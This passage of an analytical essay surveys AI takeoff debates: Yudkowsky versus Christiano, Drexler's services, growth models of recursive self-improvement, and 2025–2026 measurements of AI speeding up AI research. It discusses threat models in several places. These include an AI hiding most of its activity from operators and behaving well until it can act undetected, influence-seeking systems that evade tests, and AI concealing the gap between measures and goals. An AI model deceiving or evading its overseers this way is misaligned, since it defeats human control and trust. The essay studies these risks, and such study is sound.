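Land speed records show that progress can speed up greatly without a large jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising 164, about ninety times as fast, yet no single record was more than 25 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate of large discontinuities low, then considers reasons why AI might be unusual, beginning with the evolution of humans. History makes a jump in AI unlikely by default, but it gives much less reassurance about a ninetyfold acceleration.

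### A smooth curve with abrupt effects

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds* and then argued with Christiano directly. He agreed that some weaker system would come before the dangerous one, but he didn't think this would help anybody. His examples were that Fermi's team had an almost critical pile an hour before it had a critical one, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80 per cent slower than their aeroplane.

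Christiano's argument assumes that a system with nearly all of the technology will have nearly all of the effect, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to accept this. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Anyone who had known what to measure would have seen the same steady progress in both years.

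Yudkowsky also doubted that economic data would show dangerous AI approaching. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone. Designing a vaccine already took about a day, he wrote, but getting permission to sell it took years, so faster design would change little.

His most important example for the AI exception is an AI with aims of its own that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators. It has every reason to behave well, because they would otherwise catch it. A later system that can hide everything has reason to act on its aims, so a rise of perhaps a few per cent in ability changes its behaviour completely. The operators might even welcome the earlier system's good behaviour as a sign that their methods work.

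Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by pointing out that evolution was not selecting for technology or science, so a simple change could make an animal far better at both. AI companies will look for any change that makes their systems much more useful, so they should find the easy ones early. He thought DeepMind's sudden success at Go, which Yudkowsky kept citing, came from a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the pace. Such a sudden advance becomes much harder once an industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars. He also complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit when progress surprised people but would not say in advance what he expected.

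Christiano seems right about abilities that companies sell and measure. No company sells an AI's ability to deceive the company itself, so the argument from investment doesn't apply to the concealment example. But that example assumes an AI can judge accurately how well it is hiding. With many systems in use, some should overestimate how well they are hiding, act too early and get caught. That would give people the survivable accident that Yudkowsky thought they would never get.

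Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, and both failed the sixth problem, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Christiano had said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. He had also said that the bet gave little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. The bet was a good test only of how well each could forecast AI's ability at mathematics.

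### Drexler's services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the field of AI would improve recursively if developers automated its research tasks one after another, even if no single system rewrote itself. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had largely assumed that recursive improvement meant a machine improving itself. In Drexler's account, separate, specialised systems take over tasks such as designing a network, running an experiment and checking the result, and each improvement helps with the next.

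Drexler's workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), describe "comprehensive AI services", a collection of AI services that can learn to do anything a general intelligence could, because one of them develops new services. Drexler thought that powerful self-modifying agents would appear, if at all, in a world that already had superintelligent services to deal with them. In an earlier EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that developers were already putting each advance in learning techniques straight back into research.

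In Drexler's account, recursive self-improvement can be fast without involving a single machine that escapes control. He called automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He believed people could guide and monitor the work from outside the central research loop without slowing it down. That is plausible for a translation program but harder to believe of the research itself, where checking a result can take longer than producing it. He also warned that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, empower bad actors and supply addictive products, and he wanted further study of how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent. He called his model partly a recommendation, so its safety depends on developers choosing to keep systems bounded even though customers may prefer one system that does everything.

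### The same conclusion from new premises

If progress is continuous, people get warnings, they can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments have something to react to. Raemon, a commenter quoted by Astral Codex Ten, still found continuous progress potentially more frightening than a sudden jump, because a plan made at one stage could be useless by the next, and ordinary, unintelligent systems might kill everyone before any superintelligence arrived.

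Tom Adamczewski described the wider change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). The early case, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out most fully, relied on a jump by a single project. By 2019 many people who worried about AI no longer expected a jump, or at least no longer based their case on one. They still thought AI was exceptionally dangerous, but their newer reasons had been argued much less carefully in print than the old ones.

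People who keep a conclusion after giving up the argument for it often have other reasons to believe it, though the switch looks suspicious. The new reasons need the same scrutiny as the old ones. Ben Garfinkel, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, applied some of that scrutiny in a 2018 talk, *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?* He granted that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution. But someone alive at the start of that revolution could have seen its importance and still not known how to make it turn out better for later generations.

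In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Garfinkel said that the classic arguments imagine something like a "brain in a box", a general intelligence that appears after years of much weaker systems. Under gradual progress, developers would run into the problem of bad goals early and often. A cleaning robot that damages furniture will not sell, so its makers have to improve its behaviour along with its skill. This is social adaptation again, driven by customers, and it works as long as they can tell that something is wrong.

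### What failure looks like

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two disasters that unfold more slowly than the familiar AI catastrophe, in which a malicious AI takes its makers by surprise and quickly overpowers the world. He thought that familiar picture was probably wrong.

In the first, AI gets very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. A police department wants less crime, but it can measure only reported crime, which it can reduce by discouraging reports. People also want to live well, and they can measure how satisfied they say they are. Human judgement currently makes up for some of the difference between the goal and the measure. As AI takes over more decisions, those decisions more often serve the measure instead of the goal, and the systems have reason to hide the difference. Companies report profits and citizens report contentment, but people gradually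 lose the ability to tell whether the reports are true, and by then they can no longer control the direction society takes.

The second disaster starts in training, where developers select systems that perform well. A system that seeks influence will perform well as long as doing so brings it influence. Such systems could spread through the economy and behave acceptably for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack causes some of them to fail, those failures set off others, and people can't regain control of systems they depend on.

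Hanson replied in April 2019 that Christiano was describing a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting an employee or manager to serve the person who hired them. Economists have studied this problem for decades, and Hanson found nothing in their work to suggest that the losses become catastrophic when the agent is much smarter than the principal. This is a serious objection to the first disaster, because societies already live with misleading measures and sometimes replace them. Journalists expose false crime figures, and voters notice burglaries even when the figures omit them. However, economists generally assume that there are courts and rivals the agent doesn't control. The comparison with a dishonest manager is much less useful if AI also runs the audit, the newspaper and the court's research.

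The second disaster is more severe and depends on more assumptions. Training has to produce many influence-seeking systems, tests have to miss them, and their failures have to coincide. Small failures would probably come first, as they did with boilers. Christiano allowed for this, but he worried that fixing the visible failures would leave in place the systems best at avoiding notice.

### Gradual disempowerment

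Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describing a risk that doesn't depend on AI having hidden aims. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these institutions depended on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. People who are needed can strike, refuse or leave, which gives them influence beyond their votes.

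AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes this need for people one job at a time. Each replacement makes sense to the firm or ministry that makes it, and competitors that refuse fall behind. Losses of economic and political power also reinforce each other. A state that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens, and citizens with less political power are less able to protect their share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them, even if no AI ever rebelled.

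Oil states are a partial precedent. Governments funded by oil need little from their citizens, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it still is. Pensioners in most rich countries do little paid work, yet they keep their votes, their property and much political attention. So people can keep power after their labour stops being valuable, at least while people still hold the guns and write the software.

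AI systems that faithfully serve their users could help prevent this. People could ask them where current policy was leading and how to stop it, and could act while they still had votes and property. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition can force everyone along a path that nobody wants. But people have sometimes agreed to limit competition, as they did with child labour, and good advice should make such agreements easier to reach. Their argument is most convincing for competition between countries, since no government stands above them to enforce an agreement.

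None of this supports the argument from speed, because Christiano's first disaster and gradual disempowerment could each take fifty years. But trial and error also requires that people can see their mistakes and still have the power to undo them, and both accounts challenge those conditions. If either account is right, the policy of welcoming AI and correcting it later would still fail, and AI would be an exception because people would lose their influence and be unable to get it back.

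Someone who made an exception for AI because she expected a hard takeoff, and who now expects continuous progress, therefore can't keep her conclusion just by citing Kulveit. That is a different argument, with premises about measurement, politics and competition that no forecast of takeoff speed can support or refute. Faster progress would make these dangers worse by giving institutions less time to adjust, but the dangers don't depend on recursive self-improvement. If AI stopped improving once it could do every job slightly more cheaply than a person, an explosion would be impossible, but employers would still have the same reason to replace their workers.

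## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades, models from 1995 to 2026

An intelligence explosion, unlike the slow loss of influence that Kulveit describes, depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one. Yudkowsky's k and Bostrom's recalcitrance both describe this relationship, but neither writer could measure it. Economists already had an equation for the similar question of how the growth of knowledge depends on the number of researchers and on existing knowledge.

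### From human researchers to AI labour

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an August 2026 paper by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, it is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above zero, measures how much harder new ideas become to find once people have used up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is also 0.6 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls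 by about a third each time A doubles.

A team of constant size therefore produces slower and slower growth. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because the population had, which kept increasing the supply of researchers. Thorstad gives examples of ideas becoming harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept doubling hardware capacity every two years only by using far more labour and money.

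AI changes the result because the researchers become part of what the research improves. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose AI can do research as well as people can, and does all of it. The amount of research labour is then the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

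dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, everything in front of A is a constant, k, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Each improvement now makes the next one harder to find, which lowers r by β, and adds research labour, which raises r by λ. If λ is larger than β, r is larger than 1 and growth accelerates.

In this model, the AI workforce grows but no worker gets smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

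### Three cases

If λ is 0.6, β values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give r values of 0.7, 1 and 1.3. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months in each case. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it, or 1.23 times as long when r is 0.7 and 0.81 times when r is 1.3.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
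| Second | 14.8 months | 12 months | 9.7 months |
| Third | 18.2 months | 12 months | 7.9 months |
| Fifth | 27.6 months | 12 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth | 78 months | 12 months | 1.8 months |
| All ten together | 30.3 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. When r is 1.3, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 5.3 years. Some economists reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth of this kind. Something the equation leaves out must limit growth before that date, so hardly anyone takes the infinity literally.

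When r is 0.7, AI goes on improving itself forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress can still be fast. All three cases in the table have the same first doubling time, but handing research over to AI could also make that first doubling much faster. If research became ten times as fast at the handover, the ten doublings in the r = 0.7 column would take about three years, which is less than the accelerating case takes without such a boost.

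So r determines whether progress accelerates, and a different number determines its initial speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) draws the same distinction using a model with delays. Spending more on research can make progress faster without pushing it over the threshold, and AI can cross the threshold before anyone can see an acceleration. Someone who watches only how fast AI is improving could therefore wrongly conclude that the improvement feeds on itself, or fail to notice that it does.

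### What the record of human research suggests

Nobody has yet seen AI do all of AI research, so estimates of r come from research by people. The usual method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If progress has been steady, the result equals λ/β, which economists often call the return to research. This ratio is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

Tom Davidson built an early formal model of takeoff for Open Philanthropy in 2023, centred on computing power. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if computing power stopped growing and AI could improve only its software. They estimated the rate of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that software is probably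 improving faster than the effort behind it is growing. If so, the first systems able to do all of AI research could produce far better ones within months, on the same chips. They also expected a large boost at the start, because companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Another 2025 model, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, covered the transition, when people and AI share the work and AI's share rises as it becomes more efficient.

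These estimates are too imprecise to settle whether self-improvement accelerates or fades. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Much of the probability is on the accelerating side of the threshold, but the ranges extend to both sides. Ho and Whitfill also consider the data on research inputs and outputs very imperfect. This is a bigger problem here than it would be in most fields, because a small difference in an estimate determines which column of the table applies.

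*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that imply a wide range of returns to research. At the frontier, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by an estimated 2.5-fold to tenfold each year. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year. Combining the slowest software progress with the fastest hiring gives a return to research of about 0.8, and the opposite combination gives about 3.3. Part of this spread arises because the 2.5-fold figure covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while the tenfold figure covers everything developers do to improve a model. Headcount also leaves out the growing number of chips that each researcher can use, so an estimate based on staff alone can attribute progress to added staff when it came from more experiments.

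Forecasters have been more cautious than Eth and Davidson. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a small forecasting study about "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of prediction) gave 8 per cent.

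### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that accelerating growth would last long enough to matter. He thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. He also thinks ideas become harder to find over time. AI may remember more and learn faster than people, but he believes this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

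Jones's equation already includes this difficulty in β, as Thorstad acknowledges many models do. The dispute is about whether the extra labour outweighs it, and one of Thorstad's own examples suggests that it could. Bostrom imagined recalcitrance falling as a system improves, and supported this by supposing that computers kept doubling in power under roughly constant effort. Thorstad rightly objects that the effort rose eighteen-fold in 43 years. But that is only about four doublings, while hardware capacity doubled about 21 times. If better chips had supplied proportionally more chip designers, the return to research would have been about 5. This shows that ideas can become much harder to find without becoming hard enough to prevent acceleration. It isn't evidence that hardware progress was about to become explosive, because people still had to design the chips and build new factories for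 each generation.

Thorstad's argument about duration is harder to answer. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only slightly more able than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of the field, when the easy ideas were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Thorstad also cites a 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept following the same curve. Population had been growing at an accelerating rate, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

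Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad's scepticism here but also limits it. Whether growth heads for infinity depends on the returns at every level of capability, including levels nobody has reached. Measurements over a limited range therefore cannot prove that an explosion is under way, or rule one out, without assumptions about the rest of the curve. Ord adds that growth can accelerate across many orders of magnitude before it levels off, so a physical limit is reassuring only if it is close.

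Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. This pattern depends partly on the choice of scale, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A steady rise in rating is exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent, which is an equally natural measure. And in the workforce model, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers even if none becomes smarter.

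Thorstad attacks a very strong hypothesis, that growth will go on accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says that some weaker economic claims, though contentious, deserve serious consideration. The argument from speed depends only on the weaker claim that AI passes from harmless to uncontrollable faster than people can respond. Rejecting the strong hypothesis makes that less likely, but a rise that faded after a few doublings could still make AI uncontrollable before people could respond.

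### Chips for experiments

If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and can't speed up the rest at all, the process becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad applies this limit to algorithms, and it also applies to research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of training it is good at and then stalls on the others. Some of the parts AI is good at also have little room for improvement. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already 50 per cent efficient, its speed can at most double.

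The most disputed part of AI research is running experiments, which takes enormous computing power. In 2024, about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went on experiments, and 10 per cent on the final training of models. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, its gain would depend on how far researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing better experiments. If every researcher needs a fixed number of chips to get anything done, research output would not rise at all. If better choices can partly make up for the shortage, output would rise, but less than a hundredfold. For example, it would rise tenfold if it depended equally on labour and chips, as the square root of their product.

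Whitfill and another economist, Cheryl Wu, tried to find out which case is more accurate by looking at how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Since that would be expensive, they suggest companies could instead ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips.

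Eth and Davidson think a fixed supply of chips would slow progress but not stop it. Better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them as software improved. This would sustain progress if small experiments reveal which ideas are good. Cunningham and colleagues review one study that casts doubt on that, because it found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. In an extreme version, new algorithms would bring no benefit until someone had a big enough computer to use them, and capability would stop rising soon after the supply of chips did.

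But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they knew larger computers were coming. If the supply of computing power had been fixed, they would have had reason to look for a different kind. We can't tell from the historical record how well that search would have gone, so both sides are extrapolating from a period when the numbers of chips and researchers both grew.

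The supply of chips can also grow. A company with better AI earns more and can buy more computing power, which it can use to build even better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could sustain an acceleration even without automated research. It would be slower than one driven by automated research, because the company has to sell to customers and factories have to make the chips, so other people would have more time to notice.

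### How long one round takes

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, every gain immediately contributes to further progress, but real improvements come in rounds. Someone has an idea, tests it and trains a new system, and only then can that system start work on the next idea. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it is the most important factor in whether growth heads toward infinity.

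For example, suppose r is 2, k is 1, capability starts at 1, and each round lasts three months. If gains took effect at once, capability would reach infinity after three months. If each system must wait until the previous one is finished, capability rises by its own square every round, from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after fifteen months. It stays finite because any period contains a limited number of rounds, and each adds a finite amount.

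Ord proves that growth becomes infinite in finite time only if the rounds shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period and the gains add up without limit. Beyond that, the size of the gains makes no difference. In one of his examples, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each round multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of its present level. Capability still never becomes infinite in finite time, because the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity. If the rounds shrink slightly faster, so that their total length is finite, even smaller and smaller gains are enough, as long as they add up without limit.

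Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, and in Ord's model this is the normal case. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, many economists' models would imply that it would become infinite by some finite date. But the pattern could continue forever with capability remaining finite on every date.

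Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can make rounds of self-improvement arbitrarily short. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that lets it plan and use tools) in seconds, but it will soon run out of improvements if the model inside stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that AI research would speed up as AIs took it over, settle into much faster but steady exponential growth, and finally level off.

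Burtsev calculates the speed limit that development cycles impose. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder to get a number, R, which plays much the same role as k in Fermi's pile. An extra gain in capability can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, however many researchers the developer has. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain takes at least ten months to double.

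Burtsev's model also bears on Hanson's claim that progress will be spread over many developers. Suppose each of two companies gets back only 0.7 units of improvement from every unit it makes, so that progress at either one alone would fade. If each also gains 0.5 units from every unit the other makes, every unit made by either company produces 1.2 more across the two, and progress accelerates. Hanson saw the sharing of innovations mainly as a reason why no single project would pull far ahead of the rest, but in this example sharing also causes the acceleration.

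Companies could measure their generation times, and Ord suggests that governments might require them to report the figures. A government could also set a minimum time between generations, which would prevent infinite growth but still allow growth like the rise to 3.3 million in fifteen months. Ord thinks larger steps between systems are dangerous in themselves, because society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does.

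### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, tried to estimate how strong the feedback is now. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If they were 2, 0.3 and 1, the product would be 0.6 and each gain would lead to a smaller one. If the product is above 1, progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power, but one very weak link is enough to prevent this self-sustaining acceleration.

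To quantify the links, Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

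Nobody has measured that gain directly. As a rough substitute, the economists used the period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8, during which the index rose by 16 points. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and that by the end it made them four times as productive, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. That is a gain of 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

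The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people were reporting their own productivity and because it concerns tasks that people do, while much of research is waiting for experiments to run. A lower figure would put the result further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the benefit from each point seems to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent result would be about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold.

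The threshold is just as uncertain. With everything else unchanged, the estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year would lower it from 15 per cent to about 7, while the 2.5-fold estimate would raise it to about 18. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation is weak evidence that AI had not crossed the threshold by the summer of 2026, and it doesn't give much indication of how far away the threshold is.

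### Narrow and broad ability

Recursive self-improvement needs only the abilities used to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could keep improving at optimising code, where a computer can check the result at once, without getting much better at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, and expect it in software, mathematics and games.

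Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the much stronger claim that automating AI research will not quickly produce superintelligence in general, because AI gets good at what it can practise. Programmers have left behind vast amounts of code that AI can learn from directly, whereas the available text for most other jobs only describes the work. Claude can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion, he says, but isn't great at playing it. There is no collection of records from which a system could learn to raise money for a company or negotiate with an armed group, so the ability to learn more from each example would not help.

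Reed doubts that automated researchers could simulate the missing experience, since they couldn't tell whether a new system was better at a job they couldn't observe. Even in programming, the people in charge of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. He also argues that some of the information doesn't exist yet, because what customers want becomes known only when someone offers them a product and they buy it or don't. An AI that improved itself in isolation would thus get better at its own tests and do badly outside them. The "Goodhart" in his title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

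AlphaGo Zero's success without human games fits this account well, because a program can use the rules of Go to determine immediately and reliably whether it has won, and most work has no such rules. One objection is that people start new jobs without a million recorded examples and learn as they go, and an AI that could do the same would need little practice in advance. Reed answers that nobody can develop a good method of learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow system might discover such a method while pursuing better benchmark scores, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad. Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

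If he is right, society has a much better chance of adapting. AI would have to learn medicine and management by doing them, at the speed of the outside world, and customers would see its early mistakes. But many people already use AI at work, so companies may gather the experience faster than the word "deployment" suggests. Some of the most dangerous abilities may also be narrow. Breaking into computer systems, for example, is done in code and has a clear test of success, so AI could practise it in isolation, much as it practises programming.

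### Good's missing "if"

Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent it even after AI does all the research. Good's conclusion follows if improvements add to research ability faster than they use up the easy ideas, if chips and experiments don't limit the work, and if skill at AI research carries over to other areas. Each condition may or may not hold, and the first may hold for a few years and then fail.

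People can argue that AI's speed makes it an exception without sharing Good's certainty about an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that automated research would be dangerous even if it made progress only ten times as fast and never sped up further. AI would then advance by a decade's worth every year, although no definition in this debate would count that as an explosion.

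## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, 2025 and 2026

By 2026 AI companies were using their own systems for much of their research, so people could begin to measure how much AI speeds up research, which earlier writers had to infer from the history of human research. A measured speed-up would not by itself confirm Good's argument, though, because AI, like a better microscope, could double the pace of research once without causing any further acceleration.

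### A forecast with dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes the feedback loop month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to do AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. They improve twice as fast by the end of 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027, and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027.

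These factors apply only to algorithmic progress. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the overall pace (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the forecast pace. They have since become more confident in the scenario. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam wrote in September 2026 that they still describe it as roughly the future they expect, and say that events are following it more closely than they had thought likely.

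The scenario also implied that by July 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. METR measured about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier that year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, should manage about 11 hours if the usual relation between benchmark scores and task length still holds. By this measure the forecast was only a little early. But Naam pointed out that for the research tasks OpenAI's staff actually gave to AI, the corresponding length in July was about 15 minutes.

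### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have published many figures about AI's part in their research, all based on their own records or on what their staff told them. The figures measure very different things.

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Up to 20% | Work that engineers said they could hand over to Claude completely |
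| Anthropic, spring 2026 | 8 times | Code merged per day by its contributors, compared with 2021–2024 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Share of the company's merged code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 12 times | Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the newest internal model |
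| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents completed on their own |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 35% | The same for tasks of four to eight hours |

The oldest figure comes from a survey of 132 engineers described in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). The engineers gave AI mostly tedious work. A year later Claude was leading about a quarter of the research, but Naam notes that Anthropic's graph showed no cases of AI completing research tasks fully autonomously.

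Code is easy to count, but it is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much eight times as much code would increase a researcher's output. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and found that coding agents alone had more than doubled output under every standard economic model he tried. For example, if output were the square root of the product of code and all other inputs, eight times the code would mean 2.8 times the output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. The assumption about quality is the most doubtful, since people have less reason to keep code short when they no longer have to type it.

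Another problem affects productivity surveys, which is that respondents may interpret the question differently. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is one example. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a precise reading, that the company would value AI as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

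According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people does as well as the full team without agents, each remaining person does the work of about 1.7 people. The same reasoning for computing power gives a factor of about 1.4. Both estimates are far below Anthropic's twelvefold figure. They are also based on opinions, and they come from a different company, but people may think harder when asked what they would give up than when asked only to name a multiple.

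The OpenAI update also shows that agents help more with some tasks than with others. They succeeded on their own 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Success rates rose quickly for tasks of all lengths. Between March and October, they went from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

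METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence in the company's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence that appeared later, but found the argument inadequate. The survey behind it was small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the report overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

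Company figures can also understate the speedup. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true of the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two.

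### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

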